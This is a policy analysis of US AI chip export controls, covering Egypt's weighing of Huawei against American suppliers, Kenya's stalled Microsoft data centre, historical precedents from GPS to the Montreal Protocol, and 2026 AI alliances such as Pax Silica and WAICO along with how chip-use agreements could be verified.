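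Xi and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi agreed to expand cooperation on AI but signed nothing concrete, according to AFP's *Egypt moves to build $1 bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech* (2026). On 3 September, the day after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, met an unnamed "US consortium of data centre developers". Five days later, Cassava, Vodafone Business and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric agreed to build an AI data centre with Nvidia technology. The centre would start at 20 megawatts, costing $200 million over three years, and could grow to 200 megawatts and $1 billion.

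American pressure may have sped up the signing of this deal, but it did not create the project. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, treats the deal as an American victory, and the timing suggests one. But Cassava already had Egypt on its list in March 2025. EnterpriseAM's *Pan-African tech group Cassava plans to enter Egypt’s data center market* (2026) reported in April that Cassava meant to enter the country that year, four months before Huawei's bid became public. None of the three partners is American, and the State Department is not known to have approached any of them.

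The signing did not settle the government's tender either. Cassava will rent out computing power, while Huawei bid to equip the state itself. Thompson (2026) wrote on 8 September that Egypt had not yet announced a decision on Huawei's bid. Egypt appears to have made no award to Huawei or to an American group by early December.

Egypt has also added American partners. In September its communications ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups, according to Whitehead's *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (2026). In November the American company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties announced a $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's new capital, according to XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026).

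These are plans, and African data centres often run late. Williams found no construction milestones or customer contracts for the Cassava project as of 7 November. Cassava had promised Nvidia computing power in South Africa by June 2025, but Williams says it began deploying it only in March 2026. Intelligent CIO Africa reports that the first 3,000 GPUs arrived in June. Both could be right if customers had to wait months after delivery to use the chips.

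### Denial or neglect?

A government may buy from Huawei because Washington blocked an American sale or because no American company tried to sell to it. Lifting export controls would help only in the first case.

In the Washington Examiner's *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics argues that slow and uncertain American licensing makes foreign buyers look elsewhere, and that Washington then has to spend money and political effort to win them back. Mohamed Azzam, a technology management specialist, told Alhurra that Huawei's chips might be cheaper and, because of American restrictions, easier to obtain.

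But there is no public record of Egypt seeking American chips for this project and being turned down. TheCUBE Research concludes that the licence requirement was not an obstacle because so little was on sale. Stout himself writes that American chip companies had long treated Egypt as a minor market. American technology diplomacy in the region focused on Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and Egypt attracted attention only after Huawei bid.

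Licensing could still have contributed to the neglect. Applying for a licence takes much the same effort for a small order as for a large one. A company may accept months of negotiation to sell 35,000 chips to G42, but it has less reason to do so to sell 300 chips in Cairo. If that happened, the licence requirement kept American sellers away without BIS refusing an application, and the effect would not appear in official records.

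If licensing were the main obstacle, American companies should have been far more active in African countries with no licence requirement than in Egypt. South Africa fits this prediction better than Kenya does, because Cassava began there, although it was also building on facilities it already had in the country.

### Kenya had permission but not power

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya's Rift Valley. It would run on geothermal energy, starting at about 100 megawatts and growing to 1 gigawatt. Quartz (2026) describes the project as a counterweight to Chinese technology companies in Africa. Two years later it had stalled, and according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), it was unlikely to go ahead.

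Ruto blamed a lack of electricity, saying Kenya would have to "switch off half the country" to power the data centre, presumably at its full gigawatt. Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns* reports that he said Kenya needs at least 10,000 megawatts of generating capacity for industry and AI. His technology envoy, Philip Thigo, denied that the government had abandoned the project.

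Microsoft and the government also disagreed about whether the government should guarantee annual payments for computing capacity, as Microsoft wanted, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware and Reuters' *Microsoft’s African data center falters on payment demands, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Such a guarantee makes the state pay even if it finds no use for the servers. No American rule prevented Microsoft from shipping the chips.

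Weak grids explain why Africa has so few AI data centres, but not why a government would prefer Chinese ones. Huawei's chips use more energy for the same work, so a country short of power should if anything prefer Nvidia's. For power supply, a project's size may matter more than its supplier, because a 2,008-chip system needs far less electricity than a 100-megawatt campus. When Kenya lost an American project, its government fell back on a 60-megawatt site with a local developer, EcoCloud, rather than turning to China.

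### The advantage of already running the network

Huawei had a strong position in North Africa before the chip controls of October 2022. In *Huawei in North Africa*, El Kadi (2022) points to the technology upgrades and workforce training that developing countries seek from foreign suppliers to explain why Egypt and Algeria chose the company. Her account appeared a month before the controls, so they cannot have caused that choice.

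Huawei has worked in Egypt for about 25 years. In 2024 it opened the country's first public cloud region, a group of data centres that rents out computing and storage, and announced plans to invest $300 million over five years. It has trained 10,000 developers there. In September 2024, China and Egypt announced agreements on training, chip-design research and an open Arabic language model.

A supplier in this position has an advantage when a ministry wants AI. It already has engineers in the country, officials know how to contract with it, and some of the programmers who would use the new system have learned its tools. An American company would first have to build much of this, for an order worth very little to it.

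Huawei has a local advantage but does not dominate cloud computing across the Middle East and North Africa. Wilson Center's *Cloud Competition is Heating up in MENA and China Expands its Presence* counts three cloud regions each for Amazon and Google, four for Microsoft, and two for Huawei, one in Egypt and one in Saudi Arabia. IBM also has data centres in Egypt.

Chinese AI models can spread through the same relationships. Huawei, for example, has helped DeepSeek's models spread in Africa. Egypt and Uganda have also used Qwen in national models, although American open-weight models were free to download.

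Finance may matter more than any of this. Egypt owes more than $165 billion abroad, its IMF programme ends in December 2026, and its income from the Suez Canal has fallen. Egypt has doubled its currency swap line with China, which makes it easier to pay a Chinese supplier without spending dollars. TheCUBE Research expects these pressures to decide the tender and thinks a dollar bid without a cheap loan can't compete. It cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than $30 billion in Chinese state credit lines for Huawei's customers. Analysts said this let Huawei undercut its rivals by about 30 per cent.

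Nobody has published the price or loan terms of the Egyptian bid, so we can only guess how it would be financed. Huawei was quoting about $37,000 for a 950DT card in China, and at that price the chips alone would cost at most about $74 million. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) reports that Egypt has discussed spending several hundred million dollars a year on data centres and cloud services. Egypt could probably afford the chips, though finding the foreign currency might be harder.

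The Cassava project also shows that American technology can reach Egypt without a Chinese-style loan. Foreign investors are supposed to put up the first $200 million and earn it back from paying customers. A military or surveillance system has no paying customers, so the state has to fund it. Chinese credit should therefore matter most for the kind of project Huawei bid on.

African governments' long experience with Huawei has also given them reasons for caution. Le Monde reported in 2018 that data had been sent to Shanghai every night for five years from the African Union's headquarters, which Huawei had equipped. All parties denied it. The Wall Street Journal found that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, though it found no evidence that Huawei's leaders were involved. Some officials will see that as a warning about what a supplier's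 engineers can access, while others may see such help as a useful service.

Egypt also has $1.3 billion a year in American military aid to lose, and BIS has warned that using some Ascend chips could break American export rules. Egypt considered the bid anyway, perhaps because it doubted that the United States would risk the wider relationship over 2,008 chips.

### Partnership without alignment

Egyptian officials say their aims are business and control over data. Hindi wants Egypt to become a regional hub for data centres. He presented the Cassava project as a way to keep Egyptian data in the country, according to Business Times' *Cassava Technologies partners Vodafone and Elsewedy Electric to form Africa Data Centers*. But Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant, told Alhurra that a server in Egypt does not guarantee local control over its software, encryption keys and updates. This applies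 equally to American and Chinese equipment.

Outside researchers think Egypt is deliberately balancing its ties with foreign powers. The Belfer Center (2026) calls its approach "strategic partnership without strategic alignment", meaning that Egypt puts the United States first but has spent a decade building ties with China, Russia and Europe. Egypt also relies on outside money for the large construction projects that underpin the government's legitimacy. Ahmed Aboudouh of Chatham House told L'Orient Today that Egypt is hedging "like everyone else in the region". The Washington Institute says China has generally been more willing than the United States to offer Egypt investment, construction and advanced technology.

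On this view, Huawei's bid helped Egypt whether or not it succeeded, because it got Washington's attention. Other African governments may draw the same lesson. Adeli notes that the United States now negotiates access country by country, which rewards states that can show they have another offer.

Adams wants African states to negotiate together instead. He urges them to use the African Union to form a common position on AI and pool money for infrastructure, so that they become participants in AI geopolitics rather than spectators. He suggests India, Brazil and the Middle East as alternative partners and does not mention China. This is one lawyer's view, not any government's policy, but it is a response to the diffusion rule that favors neither bloc.

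None of these projects tested whether an offer of chips could bring an African state into an international agreement on AI. As far as is known, neither Huawei nor the American side asked Egypt to limit its own AI development, and Microsoft's dispute with Kenya was about payments. The Kenyan case suggests that such an offer may have limited appeal, because access, *A* in the earlier inequality, is worth little to a state that cannot power or pay for a large data centre. Kenya would probably gain more from help financing electricity than from a larger quota of chips.

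## What happened in earlier cases of technology denial?

American controls on AI chips are only four years old, which is too recent for any state subject to them to have built a substitute. In the five older cases below, states with enough money and skill often replaced what another state withheld or might withhold, but the best substitutes took more than twenty years to develop. States joined agreements in large numbers only where membership secured access to the technology, and even there they had other reasons to join.

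### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites let a receiver work out its position and the exact time. Anyone can use the civilian signal for free. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made that signal less accurate, a practice called selective availability, so that its own forces would benefit more than anyone else's. It could also have denied the signal in a crisis. The threat was unconditional because no government could remove that risk by accepting obligations.

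Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of being denied GPS drove allies and rivals to build alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe's history supports this only in part. According to Lembke's *The Politics of Galileo* (2001), Europeans had neglected satellite navigation because they believed a military system would never be open to the public. They became interested once civilians could use GPS, which created a market they wanted to compete in and a dependence that worried them. Aviation authorities also wanted satellites to guide aircraft through crowded skies.

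The European Commission proposed a European role in satellite navigation in 1994 and named its planned system Galileo in 1999. France, Italy and Spain mainly wanted independence, while Germany, the Netherlands and Britain were more interested in the commercial market. President Jacques Chirac said that without Galileo, Europe would become an "American vassal". But Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, saw no chance that the United States would shut off GPS for Europe. SpaceNews reported that American officials called the idea inconceivable, yet the Commission kept using it to justify the project. Fear of denial was partly used to sell a project that European governments wanted anyway.

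Washington might have weakened the case for Galileo by giving other countries a say in how it ran GPS, though Lewis doubts that this would have satisfied Europe. An American commission had raised the idea in 1995, but officials were reluctant. Instead, the United States argued that a modernised GPS would make Galileo unnecessary. In December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, warned European defence ministers that Galileo's signals could interfere with a planned GPS military signal.

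By 2003 American officials had accepted that they could not stop Galileo. They proposed making it a subordinate part of GPS, then settled for two independent but compatible systems. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2004) announced the agreement on 26 June 2004. Europe protected the American military signal, the United States adopted Europe's design for a future civilian signal, and both sides promised not to discriminate against each other's companies.

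Galileo took longer than planned. In 2000 the Commission expected to build it for €3.25 billion and offer full services in 2008. Initial services began in December 2016, 22 years after the first proposal, and ESA's *Galileo General Introduction* (2025) still described the system as moving towards full capability.

Europe benefited from its Galileo navigation project long before the system worked. President Clinton had promised to end selective availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals, by 2006. He ended it in 2000, partly because officials feared that a degraded signal would encourage other countries to build their own systems. But American satellites could still degrade the signal, and a government advisory board thought this bred mistrust abroad, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2007 the Pentagon decided to leave the feature off new satellites, which was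 a stronger assurance than a promise not to use it. Likewise, a supplier of AI chips would reassure buyers more by leaving out the ability to disable chips remotely than by promising not to use it.

China had more reason than Europe to fear losing access to GPS. In *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, Chan reports a retired Chinese officer's claim that the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996 prompted China to build its own global navigation system. China's military had reportedly concluded that it lost track of missiles it had fired because GPS was disrupted. Nobody has confirmed the disruption, and *China's BeiDou* (Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden, 2023) dates the start of China's work to the 1980s. The crisis probably strengthened a decision Chinese leaders had already made.

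China launched the first satellites of its navigation system, BeiDou, in 2000. BeiDou covered the Asia-Pacific region by 2012 and the whole world by 2020. It has more satellites than GPS, and receivers in 130 of 195 countries can pick up BeiDou satellites more often than American ones. China also uses BeiDou to sell other technology. BeiDou's first foreign partnership, with Thailand in 2013, supplied more than $300 million of projects in disaster relief, power distribution and transport.

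Thailand did not have to give up GPS in return. Since 2013 phone makers have built receivers that combine signals from several systems, so people can use both. Japan hedged differently, by building a regional system designed to work with GPS under an agreement it had reached with Washington in 1998. AI buyers can also mix suppliers, but this is more expensive because they have to adapt their software.

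### Satellites without American parts

The American controls on satellite parts resemble the chip controls more closely, because they also covered American components inside foreign products. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed in 1996, American companies helped to investigate, and the US government concluded that they had taught China too much about launching rockets. In 1998 Congress reclassified all satellites and their parts as weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. From 1999 they came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). European companies could obtain them only with American licences, and China could not obtain them at all.

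The US government rarely refused those licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) surveyed 274 American space businesses, of which 202 replied. The government had denied less than 1 per cent of ITAR applications from 2003 to 2006, yet companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because licensing took so long. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had reason to report large losses. Even so, the survey shows why a low refusal rate for AI chips would not prove that buyers had easy access.

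European companies began to avoid American parts. From 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, advertised "ITAR-free" satellites that customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets. The first was launched in April 2005. *China Launches New Communications Satellite*, a report of a later launch, describes Thales as the only Western manufacturer of ITAR-free satellites. Some American companies also said in the 2007 survey that the European Space Agency was paying for European substitutes.

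The satellites turned out to be only partly independent of American suppliers. In August 2013 Thales said that its American suppliers had been mislabelling controlled parts as unrestricted since about 2000, according to SpaceNews. The State Department (2013) announced a settlement that month with one American supplier, Aeroflex. Thales had already stopped selling the satellites as ITAR-free, after about half a dozen Chinese launches. SpaceNews reported that it then had to move a satellite for Turkmenistan from a Chinese rocket to a SpaceX one. Replacing the remaining American parts would have required a long-term investment that Thales had not committed to.

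Sources disagree about how much business American manufacturers lost because of the controls. The Space Review and Breaking Defense, which cites CSIS, report steep falls in the American share of the market. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, argues that such comparisons end too early.

| Source | What it counts | Before the 1999 change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government survey of 2007, cited by Hoffner | Satellite manufacturing | 63 per cent (1996–98) | 41 per cent (2002–05) |
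| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83 per cent | 50 per cent |
| CSIS, cited by Breaking Defense | "Space commerce" | About 70 per cent | Under 30 per cent by 2008 |
| Hoffner | Satellite manufacturing revenue | | 69 per cent in 2013, with the controls still in force |

Hoffner also points out that the statistics record a satellite's revenue at launch, often at least three years after the order. Many satellites launched from 1996 to 1998 were therefore ordered under earlier arms controls, which makes those years a poor baseline. The telecommunications crash of 2001 also bankrupted several American customers. But because of the delay, orders lost soon after 1999 would show up in the figures for 2002 to 2005, when the American share was low. The controls may well have caused part of that fall, but they are unlikely to have caused a lasting one, because the American share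 recovered before Washington loosened the rules in 2014.

Even then, Washington kept the ban on sending satellites and parts to China. China's space programme had grown anyway, because orders from its own government kept its rocket makers busy. CSET concludes from the satellite case that export controls can delay a determined rival but seldom stop it. They work best when a few places dominate supply, and become less effective as the technology becomes common.

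### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and India

In both satellite cases, the refused state had no agreement it could join. States that were denied nuclear technology could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which is why Belfield used it as a model for the Secure Chips Agreement. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections in exchange for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 190 states belong to the treaty.

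Access to reactors can't explain most of these memberships, because only about thirty countries have nuclear power plants. Many of the other members had no plans for nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by joining. Access mattered more to states that had more to give up. South Korea was secretly exploring nuclear weapons when it ratified the treaty in April 1975. At the time, it was trying to buy a Canadian reactor, and both Canada and the United States were pressing it to join.

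Research on the treaty's success emphasises American and Soviet power more than the promise of technology. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the superpowers cooperated to hold back other states, including their own allies. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) found that American sanctions rarely stopped existing weapons programmes, but that the threat of sanctions deterred states that depended on the United States from starting one. This matches Drezner's argument about threats. Unlike the superpowers in the nuclear case, the United States and China are rival suppliers of AI.

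India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the terms discriminatory. Only states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep one. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to states such as India unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection.

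India adapted the Canadian design and built its own reactors, but progress was slow. It had planned 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 and reached about 2,700. Not all exporters refused to supply India, and in the early 1980s France replaced the United States as fuel supplier to one Indian plant. By 2008 a uranium shortage was keeping Indian reactors well below full output.

That September the suppliers exempted India after the United States urged them to. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, put 14 reactors under inspection and continue its pause in nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and remained outside the treaty. The refusal had slowed India's nuclear power programme and helped win some commitments from India, though only after 34 years. The United States also wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, so the uranium shortage was not the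 only reason for the deal.

India's exemption made the original offer less convincing to other states. Those that had given up the option of nuclear weapons to obtain technology saw India get the technology without doing so. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not receive it, but China went on building reactors there.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosols. From 1990 members could not import the main chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them. A non-member could keep trading if the members found that it was meeting the same limits.

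China and India could make CFCs themselves, so a ban on imports did not threaten their basic supply. But they stood to lose export markets and easy access to the newer chemicals that would replace CFCs. Both refused to join the Montreal Protocol without financial help. In June 1990 the members agreed to create a fund of $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production.

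These two countries joined after getting the fund they had demanded, which suggests that money mattered more to them than the trade ban. But the export ban was due to begin six months after India joined, so there was pressure from trade too. Trade better explains why South Korea joined, since it exported refrigerators and cars, which the trade rules could affect, and promised not to seek money from the fund. Barrett (2003), in *Environment and Statecraft*, argues that the trade restrictions made staying out unattractive while the fund made joining acceptable to poorer countries. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, so members seldom had to enforce the ban.

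The same threat would be harder to use in an AI agreement. Members of the ozone agreement agreed to stop using the chemicals they refused to trade, and industry was already developing replacements. Members of a chip agreement would keep buying and using the chips while outsiders went without, which could cause the resentment Belfield expected. The ozone case is more useful as evidence that a fund can bring in states that a trade ban alone would not.

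### The campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment

From 2018, the United States asked other governments to refuse 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, warning that China could use it to spy or to disrupt communications. No American company sold a full alternative, but Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea did. The United States had little 5G technology of its own to withhold, so it threatened to withhold intelligence. In March 2019, for example, the American ambassador in Berlin warned Germany that it might receive less intelligence if it let Huawei into its 5G networks.

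That threat did not immediately persuade even Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners. In January 2020 Britain decided to allow Huawei into part of its network, with a cap of 35 per cent. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. This changed Britain's decision by making Huawei's product worse, since British security officials concluded that the company would have to use parts they could not vouch for. In July the British government banned new purchases and ordered the removal of existing equipment.

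The number of countries that excluded Huawei depends on how exclusion is defined. By the end of 2020, the State Department listed about 60 countries as members of its Clean Network, a programme for keeping untrusted suppliers out of telecommunications, including 26 of the European Union's 27 members. But in June 2023 the European Commission said only ten member states had restricted or excluded suppliers they considered high-risk. Germany agreed on changes with its telecom operators a year later and gave them until the end of 2029 to finish.

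Australia, Japan, Sweden and Canada also shut Huawei out of 5G, formally or in practice. Most governments in the Gulf, Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America did not. Brazil let operators use Huawei equipment in their commercial networks but required a separate, more secure network for the federal government. Huawei had announced 91 commercial 5G contracts by February 2020, 47 of them in Europe, although some of those customers later had to replace the company's equipment.

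Alliance with the United States predicts these choices better than equipment quality does. Cost also mattered, because Huawei was often cheaper and many operators already used its 4G equipment. The European figures also give reason for caution about AI agreements, since governments signed on to an American initiative and then left Huawei in their networks.

### What the cases suggest about chips and models

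| Case | Could joining secure access? | Substitute | What the refused states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, Europe | No agreement removed the risk | Galileo, of high quality, 22 years after the first proposal | Built it, remained American allies and made the two systems compatible |
| GPS, China | No | BeiDou, worldwide 24 years after the 1996 crisis | Built it and promoted it abroad |
| Satellite parts | Not for China; Europeans needed licences | "ITAR-free" satellites, launched within six years but containing controlled parts | China developed its own industry; Thales gave up the product by 2013 |
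| Nuclear supply, India | Yes, but only by giving up nuclear weapons | Home-built reactors, slow to arrive and short of fuel | Stayed out and won an exemption after 34 years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes, and non-members that complied could also trade | CFCs were easy to make; replacements were harder | All joined by 2009, many with financial help |
| Huawei's 5G equipment | Washington offered no technology in return | European and Korean equipment, available at once but often dearer | Many close allies excluded Huawei; most other states did not |

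Conditional denial worked best where the obligations were light for most states and members offered help as well as threats. India would have had to give up its nuclear deterrent to join, and three decades of restricted supply did not make access worth that much (in the inequality for joining, *C* was too high for any plausible *A*). Most governments have no AI project they value as India valued its weapons, so they might give up little under an agreement that limited only the most dangerous development. A state that hoped to train leading models itself would give up more.

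States that built or bought substitutes did not reliably join another bloc. Europe built Galileo while remaining in NATO, and India grew closer to the United States after decades of American nuclear restrictions. Brazil used Huawei and still bought American technology. China did supply BeiDou to other countries, but only after the system was good enough to promote, and those countries could keep using GPS.

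Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these are famous partly because of how they turned out. Galileo and India's bomb attract historians because the party that was refused went ahead on its own. The cases above probably include too few governments that gave in when they were only threatened, a problem Drezner identified in research on sanctions. The Montreal Protocol biases the sample in the other direction, because people often choose it as an example of a treaty that worked.

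The older technologies also changed more slowly. Europe could take 22 years to build its own navigation system because such systems remain useful for decades. If a country took that long to copy an Nvidia chip, the chip would be obsolete by the time it was finished. Home production is therefore a poorer answer to denial for AI chips than it was for satellites or reactors, and buying from an existing supplier such as Huawei is relatively more attractive.

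AI models may follow the precedent of encryption software. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, but researchers published the methods and programmers shared the code. By 2000 the government had largely abandoned those controls, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Open-weight models are similarly easy to copy. Chips are more like the satellite parts CSET studied, because a few companies in a few countries still control the supply of chips.

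## Do states that are refused technology join agreements, and on what terms?

States facing American chip restrictions have joined agreements led by Washington and others led by Beijing. These agreements don't show whether refusing a state chips can bring it into a safety agreement. No agreement in force trades chips for limits on AI development, so no one has directly tested Belfield's claim that such a trade would recruit members. The promises Washington has obtained in exchange for chips concerned China, data-centre security and investment.

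### What a state can join in December 2026

The United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, in December 2025. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. The membership figures below come from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

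| Agreement or body | Who belongs | What members promise | Does chip access depend on joining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | Seven states at the launch, 25 signatories by August 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains, investment security and sensitive technology | No |
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 countries | Policies that favour the growth of AI | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | Ten Pax Silica members | Coordination through five working groups | No |
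| American AI Exports Program | Companies, not states | Nothing, though buyers must follow American export rules | No; it is one way to buy |
| Bilateral deals, such as the Emirati one | The United States and one government | Limits on Chinese ties, security measures, investment | Yes |
| WAICO | 29 founders, and eight more states soon after | Cooperation on developing and governing AI | No |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members may join the dialogue | Nothing binding | No |

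The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a statement of intentions. For AI technology, its signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", but the text does not define a trusted partner, specify a number of chips or provide a remedy if access ends. The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is more specific about what to protect, including software, components and production know-how. But according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), it creates no treaty-like obligations and bans no trade.

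A government that tried to honor both the AI Opportunity Statement and a safety agreement could find them in conflict. The statement's signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), while Belfield's agency would require members to regulate their largest developers.

The American AI Exports Program began with an executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services and models, and the US government helps finance and promote the ones it selects. A foreign government can be a customer but not a member.

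WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation with a founding treaty, so it is formally a stronger commitment than Pax Silica. The substance of that commitment is harder to judge because WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China is not known to have promised members any chips, and Huawei's chip shortage would make such a promise hard to keep.

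The UN General Assembly created its AI scientific panel and annual AI dialogue in August 2025. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and neither body deals with military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. These bodies are the most inclusive on the list, but they place no obligations on states and cannot deny them anything.

### Restricted states have gone both ways

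At least five of the 22 states that have needed American chip licences since 2023 have signed the WAICO treaty. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan were founders, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Vietnam and Georgia signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). At least two others, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, chose Pax Silica.

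Of the 22 states that need chip licences, five (23 per cent) are reported to have signed up to WAICO, compared with 37 (19 per cent) of the UN's members. The comparison is rough, because some of the signatories not named in these reports may also need licences, but it gives little support to the idea that licence requirements push states toward Beijing. Four of the five also border China, which gives them a reason to join a Chinese organisation regardless of the chip rules.

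Some states joined WAICO without having been refused anything. Brazil and Indonesia were founders, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Both could buy advanced American chips without a licence that July. Russia and Iran, which cannot legally buy them, also joined, but it is impossible to tell whether they did so because they were denied chips or because they are hostile to Washington.

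Pax Silica membership did not protect Singapore from new restrictions. Singapore was among the first seven signatories and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, BIS announced that it would need licences for advanced chips. The same rule covered Brazil and Indonesia, both founders of WAICO, so Washington treated founders of the two groups alike. The Emirates gained easier access in July, but BIS gave military cooperation as the main reason.

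Xinhua, Fudan University, The Next Web and China Economic Review together name 20 WAICO members, none of which is among the ten San Francisco signatories. Another state may have signed with both sides, and the *Pax Silica Declaration* does not forbid it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, nevertheless calls the American group an "exclusive small circle".

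Countries also cooperate in practice across the two groups. Indonesia belongs to WAICO and not to Pax Silica, yet its officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Indonesia also features in plans for the second phase of Pax Pass, an American project to verify and speed up shipments of AI goods. Although Indonesia's memberships would place it on China's side, its conduct looks more like hedging.

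Joining can also provoke opposition at home. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against Pax Silica and a technology hub planned there, about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). The declaration itself requires very little of signatories, but the projects that come with it need land.

### When would Huawei chips keep a state out of a safety agreement?

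A safety agreement limits what a state does with AI, and a state can comply whichever supplier's chips it uses. The system that Huawei offered Egypt, for example, has 2,008 chips. If all of them were Ascend 950s running at full speed, they would perform about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> low-precision operations a second and take more than nine months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the training threshold in the diffusion rule. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, they would take about two years. Egypt could buy the system and still promise not to train a model above that threshold.

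Other members would want to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how governments could verify such a promise against a well-resourced state that wanted to cheat. The first task is to find the chips, and there are two ways to do it:

- **Inspection.** Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could begin immediately and works for Huawei and Nvidia chips alike.
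- **Location checks on the chip.** The chip itself shows roughly where it is, as in Belfield's plan. This spares the state intrusive visits, but each chip has to protect a secret key that proves its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

Under the first method, a state that had Huawei chips could join if it declared them and admitted inspectors. Under the second, Huawei would have to build in a mechanism that the other members trusted, or someone would have to add one later. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until then, a rule that accepted only chips with approved location checks could exclude Huawei's customers, even if they had never broken a limit on AI development.

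Inspectors also need to know whether they have seen every chip. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Newer training methods let scattered sites work together, so even groups of about 5,000 chips could matter. A registry of Nvidia's sales would let inspectors compare the number of chips a state received with the number they counted. They could not do this for Huawei's chips unless China also opened its sales records and factories. Inspectors could manage if one member declared a system built on Huawei's Ascend chips, but an unmonitored supplier selling to many members would make the whole count unreliable.

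Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls can make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. Supporters of denial can make this argument whether or not denial brings refused states into agreements. But the advantage lasts only while those states go without chips. If they turn to a supplier that inspectors can't monitor, the controls will have made verification harder.

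The second task is to check what the chips are used for. One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas is to limit the flow of data between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only slow links to the outside. They could still answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. This limit would probably hamper Huawei customers more than Nvidia customers, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds or thousands of them. A fair agreement would have to base the limit on computing power, not the number of chips.

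An agreement could also require members to give up the rival's products, as Microsoft required of G42. Buying from Huawei would then break the terms. Such a clause serves the aim of containing China, but it helps a safety agreement only if the rival's chips cannot be verified. It also makes Chinese membership almost impossible.

### Malaysia's promise to follow American export controls

Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States shows how a promise made in exchange for tariff concessions can restrict a state's choice of chips. President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed it in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. Malaysia agreed to align itself with American export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them or supplying goods that the controls restrict. The agreement did not promise Malaysia any chips.

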